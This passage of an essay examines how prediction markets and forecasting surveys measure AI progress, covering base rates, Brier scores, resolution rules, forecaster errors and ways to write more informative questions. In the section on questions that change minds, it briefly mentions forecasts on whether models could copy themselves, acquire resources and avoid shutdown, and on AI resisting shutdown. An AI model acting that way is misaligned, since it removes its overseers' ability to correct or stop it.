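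The timing of a test also affects what it measures. *Hindcast* (2026), which replays old prediction markets, lets models use information up to the day before each market closed. For a monthly contract on the best AI model, looking up the current leader would usually give the right forecast.

### How far "No" gets a forecaster

About three out of four questions on Polymarket resolve No, according to an analysis relayed in Bankless' *Polymarket beats the odds*. Someone who always predicts No with certainty would be right 75% of the time and have a Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Someone who always gives Yes a 25% chance would score 0.19. A forecaster with that score on these questions may know nothing beyond the base rate, the overall share that resolve Yes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* therefore compares models with the base rate within each group of questions,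 using 3,000 questions drawn from more than 600,000 Polymarket markets.

The high share of No answers partly reflects how platforms divide up their questions. If a platform lists a separate contract for each of ten companies that might have the best AI model, at least nine of the contracts will resolve No whatever happens in AI. A forecaster who always answers No would be right on at least 90% of these contracts.

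It is harder to make money by always betting No. If 75% of contracts resolve No and a No contract costs 75 cents, a trader who buys only No will break even before fees. Bankless reports that Yes contracts priced between 20 and 50 cents have won less often than their prices implied, so No would be underpriced in that range. But Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* reports that the creator of such a bot keeps losing money. Of all the wallets that have traded on the site, 84% have lost money overall.

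How well the rule works on AI questions depends on the kind of question. It was right about all three models that Kalshi listed for October 2026, but it failed on the AI Digest survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings for 2025, where all three that got an answer resolved Yes. Answering 25% each time would have given a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.26 for the survey's median forecasts and 0.25 for a constant 50%. Three ratings from one company are a tiny sample, but they show the risk of applying a base rate from sports and politics to a technology that is improving quickly.

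Average scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that look like coin tosses and 50 about events that look 5% likely. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and guesses on the rest gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but improves on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10. If the rare events are AI breakthroughs and the coin tosses are release dates, the forecaster who can foresee breakthroughs gets the worse score.

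### Mistakes about AI itself

Forecasters can also be badly wrong about AI in ways that attention to procedure would not fix. In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt began a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI tests. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems released by Steinhardt's research group. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual result was 50.3%. The forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, and the result was about 68%.

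The deadline mattered because the 50.3% score came out on that very day, 30 June. If it had come out a day later, the best MATH score at the deadline would still have been about 7%. The forecasters would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, and a prediction of no progress would have been almost exactly right.

But a longer-range forecast shows that the date wasn't the only problem. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast for 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group chosen for its good track record and its interest in AI. The group had given about a 75% chance that the score in 2026 would be lower than 50.3%, and AI reached that score in 2022. The group had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and reading the rules more carefully wouldn't have helped.

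A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress AI later made on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. For gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

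The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI. The superforecasters' general records were therefore a poor guide to how they would do on AI. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends.

A forecaster's reasons can help explain a good score. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts of MATH and MMLU accuracy for June 2023, with the reasoning behind them. Both results were well within the expected range, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). MATH accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, and MMLU accuracy was somewhat above its median. Most of the expected sources of improvement had appeared, such as larger models and better step-by-step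 reasoning. But Steinhardt had forgotten that developers would also train the larger models on more data.

That check is better evidence of how well Steinhardt understands AI than the two scores are, but the contest's rules affected its outcome too. The paper with the record MATH score included another method that improved performance by about 10%, but that method didn't count because it used training data the contest had ruled out.

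### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

If good scores on AI questions came mainly from understanding AI, they might help settle when AI will overtake people. The 2025 AI Digest survey allows a small test. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and the other half expected this to happen later. Epoch AI compared the two groups on the survey's five benchmark questions. The early group's average score was −0.014 and the later group's was 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

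Accuracy didn't distinguish the groups holding the two views, though this doesn't prove that they were equally good. People who expected human-level machines sooner did tend to predict higher benchmark scores. Predicting higher would have helped on Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high.

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean for real work, so even a perfect record on benchmarks might not settle their disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the startup Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades.

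The survey also gives a reason to doubt that skill on benchmarks carries over to other outcomes. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, but only 58% did for AI companies' revenue.

A forecaster can also score well in a single year by guessing the general pace of progress correctly. Suppose fast and slow years are equally likely, and each AI question in a large tournament has a two-thirds chance of resolving Yes in a fast year and a one-third chance in a slow one. A forecaster who gives both kinds of year equal weight answers 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who assumes that progress will be fast answers 67% every time and gets about 0.22 in a fast year and 0.33 in a slow one. The second forecaster is worse on average but will usually beat the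 first in a fast year, and adding more questions from that year makes this more likely.

Paleka and colleagues give a version of this example with coin tosses. They also quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximize the chance of finishing first, even though this made each answer somewhat less accurate.

The 2022 tournament asked the same people about both the near future and catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between their short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

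*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' estimates of long-term biological risks to those of experts, partly because superforecasters had done better than academics at estimating likely ranges for the effects of development programs. It acknowledges that this evidence is scant and that such programs are very different from biological catastrophes over the next century. The tournament's AI results, which came later, favored the experts.

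### What a good record supports

Many forecasters would object to treating careful rule-reading as a lesser skill. Someone who answers the wrong question has made a mistake, however much they know. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* tells traders to check a contract's criteria first, then offers past rulings for cases the criteria don't cover. The petroleum trade also took more than reading a rule, since the agent had to find out when the department had awarded its contracts. Checking exactly what a number measures is useful in judging AI progress too.

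A strong track record on these questions is a good reason to trust a forecaster on similar questions, but a weaker reason to trust them on different ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that superforecasters' skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a good record may reveal about a forecaster's understanding of AI. Suppose there are four equally common types of forecaster, with these chances of a good year on questions that depend mostly on deadlines and rules:

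| Type of forecaster | Chance of a good year |
|---|---|
| Reads rules well and understands AI | 90% |
| Reads rules well but doesn't understand AI | 85% |
| Understands AI but reads rules badly | 40% |
| Neither | 30% |

Before seeing any results, there is a 50% chance that a given forecaster reads rules well and a 50% chance that they understand AI. One good year raises these chances to 71% and 53%. Five good years in a row, each independent of the others, raise them to 99% and 57%. A longer record mostly adds confidence that the forecaster reads rules well, because that skill helps more on these questions.

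If the 85% and 40% were reversed, five good years would give a 99% chance that the forecaster understands AI. They might be reversed for long-range questions about what AI will be able to do, but few of those have resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a major weakness of the field. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, and half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by then.

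## Questions and readings that recover information about capability

People who want to know what AI will be able to do can learn about it before long-range questions resolve. They can write questions that depend less on resolution procedure and allow for that procedure when they read existing prices. Estimating how much they would learn from each possible question helps them choose which to ask.

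### What a question is worth

One simple measure is the *expected belief change*, the average distance that the answer will move your belief. You multiply the probability of each outcome by the size of the shift it would cause, in either direction, and add up the results:

Expected belief change = Σ P(outcome) × |belief after − belief before|

In the earlier example, a Yes has a 15% chance and would raise the belief in the capability from 0.5 to 1, while a No has an 85% chance and would lower it to 0.41. The expected size of the change is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.088 = 0.15. A direct test that always revealed the truth would move the belief by 0.5 either way. The original question is therefore expected to move the belief 30% as much as the direct test, which equals the chance that the mechanism works.

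Other measures use the reduction in uncertainty in bits, and *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of measure can change which question looks better. The paper tested whether language models can find informative questions. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, a model proposed a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day period. Its score depended on how far the market's price moved between the day before the smaller question's answer became known and the day after. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, averaged 0.016 bits. A randomly chosen hour would have scored 0.007, and the best hour, picked in hindsight, 0.129.

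Small differences in wording greatly changed how informative questions were. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. Claude asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another model asked whether they would arrest and charge one. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the market price moved enough to give Claude's question 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already knew most of the news, and the stricter question got 0.002 bits. Other news can move a price on the same day, so this case alone is weak evidence. But an AI question that resolves only after peer review may have the same problem, since most of the relevant information will be public long before then.

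### Separating publication from performance

A question writer can split the original question into two. The first is whether anyone will publish a qualifying test by the deadline. The second is whether the score will reach the threshold if someone does, and it is void if nobody does. In the example, the first is priced at 0.30 and the second at 0.50. The second price is the chance of the capability, which readers could not work out from a single price of 0.15.

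The disadvantage is that the second question is void 70% of the time. Forecasters then get nothing for their work, and Gil warns that this risk discourages them from taking part. Splitting the question also doesn't increase the expected change in belief. A published success and a published failure each have a 15% chance and would each move the belief by 0.5, so the expected change is still 0.15. Measured in bits, however, the split question provides 0.30 and the original 0.17, because a published failure is now separated from the other Nos. The main advantage of splitting is that the price is more informative before anything resolves.

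That price is misleading if labs publish mostly successes. With the earlier figures for selective publication, the second price is 0.75 although the chance of the capability is 0.50. A reader can still use the two prices to set limits on that chance. They imply a 22.5% chance of a published success and a 7.5% chance of a published failure, so the chance of the capability must lie between 22.5% and 92.5%, whatever the labs leave unpublished.

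The AI Digest survey's question about OpenAI's persuasion rating never got an answer because OpenAI dropped the category. If the survey had split off a companion question on whether OpenAI would still publish such a rating, that question would have resolved No, and forecasters who saw the change coming would have earned credit.

### Arranging the test in advance

The surest way to get a result is to commission the test and fix its models, tools, budget and publication date before asking the question. The nonprofit Active Site did something close to this in 2025, when it ran a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but as METR (2026) explains, nobody knew whether such knowledge would help a novice in the lab.

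Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use several language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe what 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted before seeing the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For the internet-only group, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%.

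Those percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, so the trial couldn't have detected a small benefit from AI. It was still large enough to show that the forecasts were wrong. With four successes among 77 people, the underlying success rate is plausibly between 2% and 13%, well below 27%. The forecasters had overestimated how much these models would help novices, and neither a lab's silence nor a strict resolver can explain the error.

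Such a test is expensive, and its results soon become outdated. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and METR's post about it came out the following February. Testing newer models requires another trial.

Parry and colleagues also asked how much the result changed forecasts of a broader risk, that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it would raise the median to 0.7%. But they expected only 7% to succeed with AI if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. They thought the result that would change their minds most was unlikely, which reduces how much a repeat of the trial can be expected to change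 their forecasts.

### Several proxies and backup sources

If no single test is reliable, a question writer can use several. Gil gives the example of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, which asked forecasters about several well-specified proxies for the developments it cared about.

Suppose three tests each have an independent 30% chance of registering the capability if it exists. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, and the expected belief change rises from 0.15 with one test to 0.33 with three. If all three depend on the same lab's decision to publish, the expected change stays at 0.15. Similarly, three questions that all rely on METR's tasks are less useful than three independent questions.

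About half of the AI Digest survey for 2025 covered benchmarks related to AI research, according to Epoch AI, and the other half covered effects on the world, such as revenue and public opinion. A survey with only benchmark questions would not have shown how much respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. But if a survey asks more questions, each may get less attention, and forecasters may not care about proxies whose connection to the main issue isn't obvious.

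Each question also needs a plan for when its source fails. Gil recommends naming an alternative in case the first source stops publishing. Revisions to published figures are harder to handle. Using the first published figure protects forecasters from later changes but preserves known mistakes, such as the modelling error that METR corrected in March 2026. The latest figure is probably more accurate, but using it means a revision can change the answer. For questions about growth, the rules can require the first and last scores to come from the same version of the test. A revision that doubles every score then has no effect, although one that changes the scores of old and new models differently still does.

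Manifold's market on METR's doubling time in 2026 has rules for two other problems. The resolver can adjust or disqualify a score if a model did much better because its training data included the test's tasks. Like the market on Epoch AI's index, this one also lets the resolver count late tests, but only if the delay gave the model no unfair advantage, such as better software tools than existed in 2026.

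Late results are common enough that Bosse and colleagues warned about them in the instructions for their AI question screeners. Under those instructions, a question is bad if the event could have happened by the resolution date but the information might come out only afterward. Waiting a few months after the deadline to resolve the question solves much of this problem, but it ties up traders' money for longer.

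### Judges, invalid questions and stated reasons

A trusted panel, such as Parallel's Resolution Council, can rule on what a question's author meant, but the ruling is informative only to people who trust the panel and care about what it judges. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute study of 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. One question in the study was whether there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) by 2030, as judged by experts chosen by the concerned side.

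Both groups gave this a 5% chance. The median concerned participant would have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% after a Yes and about 24% after a No. The median skeptic would have put it at 0.1% either way. The skeptics may have distrusted the panel, or they may have thought a theoretical solution would make little difference. Letting both sides choose the judges would address only the distrust.

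Another participant objected to a question about whether researchers would publish examples of AI models "demonstrating" certain tendencies. The participant called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because their probabilities depended so heavily on who would judge this.

A platform can let people bet separately on whether a question will turn out to be unanswerable. Augur, a market that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, offers a contract that pays out if the question is invalid. Suppose Yes costs 12 cents, No costs 68 and Invalid costs 20. The chance of a Yes if the question is valid is then 0.12/0.80 = 15%, which a reader couldn't calculate if the market had no Invalid contract. Traders can use the contract to protect themselves, and anyone who spots a flaw in the wording has a reason to buy it, but so does anyone who writes a flawed question on purpose. Gil notes that scammers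 made money by creating invalid questions on an older version of Augur.

Manifold has a separate market on whether METR's time horizon will be ambiguous. A trader in the doubling-time market asked how that market would resolve if the time horizon was ambiguous. The resolver could void the market, or could rule out the clearly wrong brackets and divide the payout among the others. The posted rules don't cover this case, so even a trader who knew the exact chance of ambiguity wouldn't know what it would cost them.

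The easiest remedy is to ask forecasters how much of their estimate depends on procedure. They can give one probability for the capability and another for a Yes resolution. In the running example, they would answer 50% and 15%, which implies a 30% chance that the mechanism works.

A trader in the doubling-time market volunteered a best guess of 2.86 months for the current doubling time, which would make the bracket for less than three months the winner. Their main worry was whether METR could measure such long time horizons. They offered to buy that bracket at 7%, but no one could infer the guess or the worry from that price alone.

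No platform can score the first probability if nobody tests the capability, so forecasters have little incentive to think hard about it. Written explanations have the same weakness, and most people don't provide them. In the 2025 survey, only the few written explanations showed that some respondents expected labs to hold back their Cybench scores.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

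Rosenberg and colleagues mainly wanted to find questions with a high expected effect on people's beliefs. In April and May 2023, the 22 participants spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. From start to end, the median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics.

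The participants proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. They estimated the chance that each would resolve Yes and the chance of a catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated each person's forecast of a catastrophe if the question resolved No.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for questions that would narrow it more.

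Rosenberg and colleagues also compared each person's most informative question with a crystal ball that would reveal whether a catastrophe will happen. The median question was about 5% as informative as the crystal ball for the concerned group and 10% for the skeptics. To illustrate the 5% figure, they describe someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 25% chance of happening and considers a question with a 20% chance of a Yes. A Yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a No would raise it to 29.7%. On average, the answer would move the forecast by 7.5 points, compared with 37.5 for the crystal ball. By this simpler measure, the question scores 20% as high as the crystal ball instead of 5%, so readers need to know how such percentages were calculated to interpret them.

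Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One asked whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. Another required five academic review articles and five top-ten phone apps made entirely by AI. Two were about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and survival. Both groups thought that idea was important, but one of the questions required only four peer-reviewed examples, which one participant said would not be very difficult to demonstrate.

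Trivial pathways may also explain some of the weak results. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may expect any Yes on a question about AI resisting shutdown to come from a technicality, while someone more worried may read the same question and imagine an AI defying a government. The first person would learn little from a Yes and the second a lot.

Mathematically, a person whose forecast is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%, so even an excellent question will look weak to a confident skeptic. The forecasts were also rough, since participants spent at most ten minutes on many of the questions.

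A related project suggests that forecasting platforms could ask more informative questions about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds on AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of these questions alongside ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative about human extinction than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

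There were only eight raters, and the process took a lot of work. The ratings also measure how informative a question is about extinction, and a question's value depends on what the person asking wants to know. The popular question on when machines will match human intelligence removed only 0.14% of the raters' uncertainty about extinction, but we would learn a great deal about capability from its answer.

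### Questions that platforms don't list

Platforms also offer only some of the questions that could be asked. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, studied 6,047 Polymarket and Kalshi contracts about Africa and Latin America. The Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, had 292 contracts with about $54.4 million in trades, while the civil war in Sudan had four with about $41,000.

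Adegbenro argues that platforms tend to list what they can settle. He scored contracts from 0 to 4 on how easily a third party could word, source and resolve them. Sports averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98, while security and conflict averaged 0.67. Listed contracts don't include what platforms rejected, so he also compiled a list of 131 political events and checked which ones had contracts. Events in the easiest third to settle were 10 percentage points more likely to have a contract than those in the hardest third. This was half the difference he had required in advance, and he reports the test as failed.

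A second prediction did hold up. Among contracts that had trades, those that were easier to settle attracted less money, and each extra point on the scale was associated with roughly half as much trading. Adegbenro attributes this to platforms accepting difficult contracts only when they expect a lot of interest. Contracts on US military action in Venezuela, for example, were hard to settle but very popular.

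The study didn't cover AI, but the same pressure probably applies there. Resolving a monthly contract on the best AI model only takes checking a web page at a set time, while resolving a question about whether AI can choose good research projects might take a panel or an expensive trial. McCaslin and colleagues found that 7% of the platform questions they collected were about harms from AI, compared with 20% of the questions from their interviews. For questions about faster AI progress, the figures were 48% and 36%. Forecasters' interests may explain part of this difference, but the number of contracts on a topic is still a poor guide to its importance.

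### Reading an AI price

A reader who sees a price on an AI question should first find the source that resolves it and the cutoff date. For example, Manifold's doubling-time market once put the chance of a doubling time under three months at 18%. Its source is METR's scores, and its cutoff is 31 December 2026.

The next step is to ask what could settle the question without any change in capability. Here, METR could revise old scores or publish too few new ones. If either seems likely, the 18% is weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving.

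It then helps to look for a contract that resolves by a different mechanism. One trader pointed to Manifold's market on the longest METR time horizon as a chance to profit from inconsistent prices. Comparing the two markets can reveal a mistake by traders, but both would share any flaw in METR's tests. The market on Epoch AI's index is a better check because it resolves on a different measure.

The reader should update their view of AI only then, and often to a range. Suppose a contract that requires a particular lab to publish a result costs 15 cents, and the reader thinks it has a 25% to 50% chance of resolving yes if the capability exists. Dividing 0.15 by each figure puts the chance of the capability between 30% and 60%. If a second contract accepts a credible demonstration by anyone and costs 40 cents, the chance must be at least 40%, ignoring fees and false yes resolutions, which narrows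 the range to 40% to 60%.

The same comparison helps explain a price change. If the first contract rises from 15 to 30 cents because the capability has become twice as likely, the second should rise from 40 to about 80. If the second stays at 40, traders have probably learned that the lab is about to publish, so the reader has little reason to change their estimate of what AI can do.
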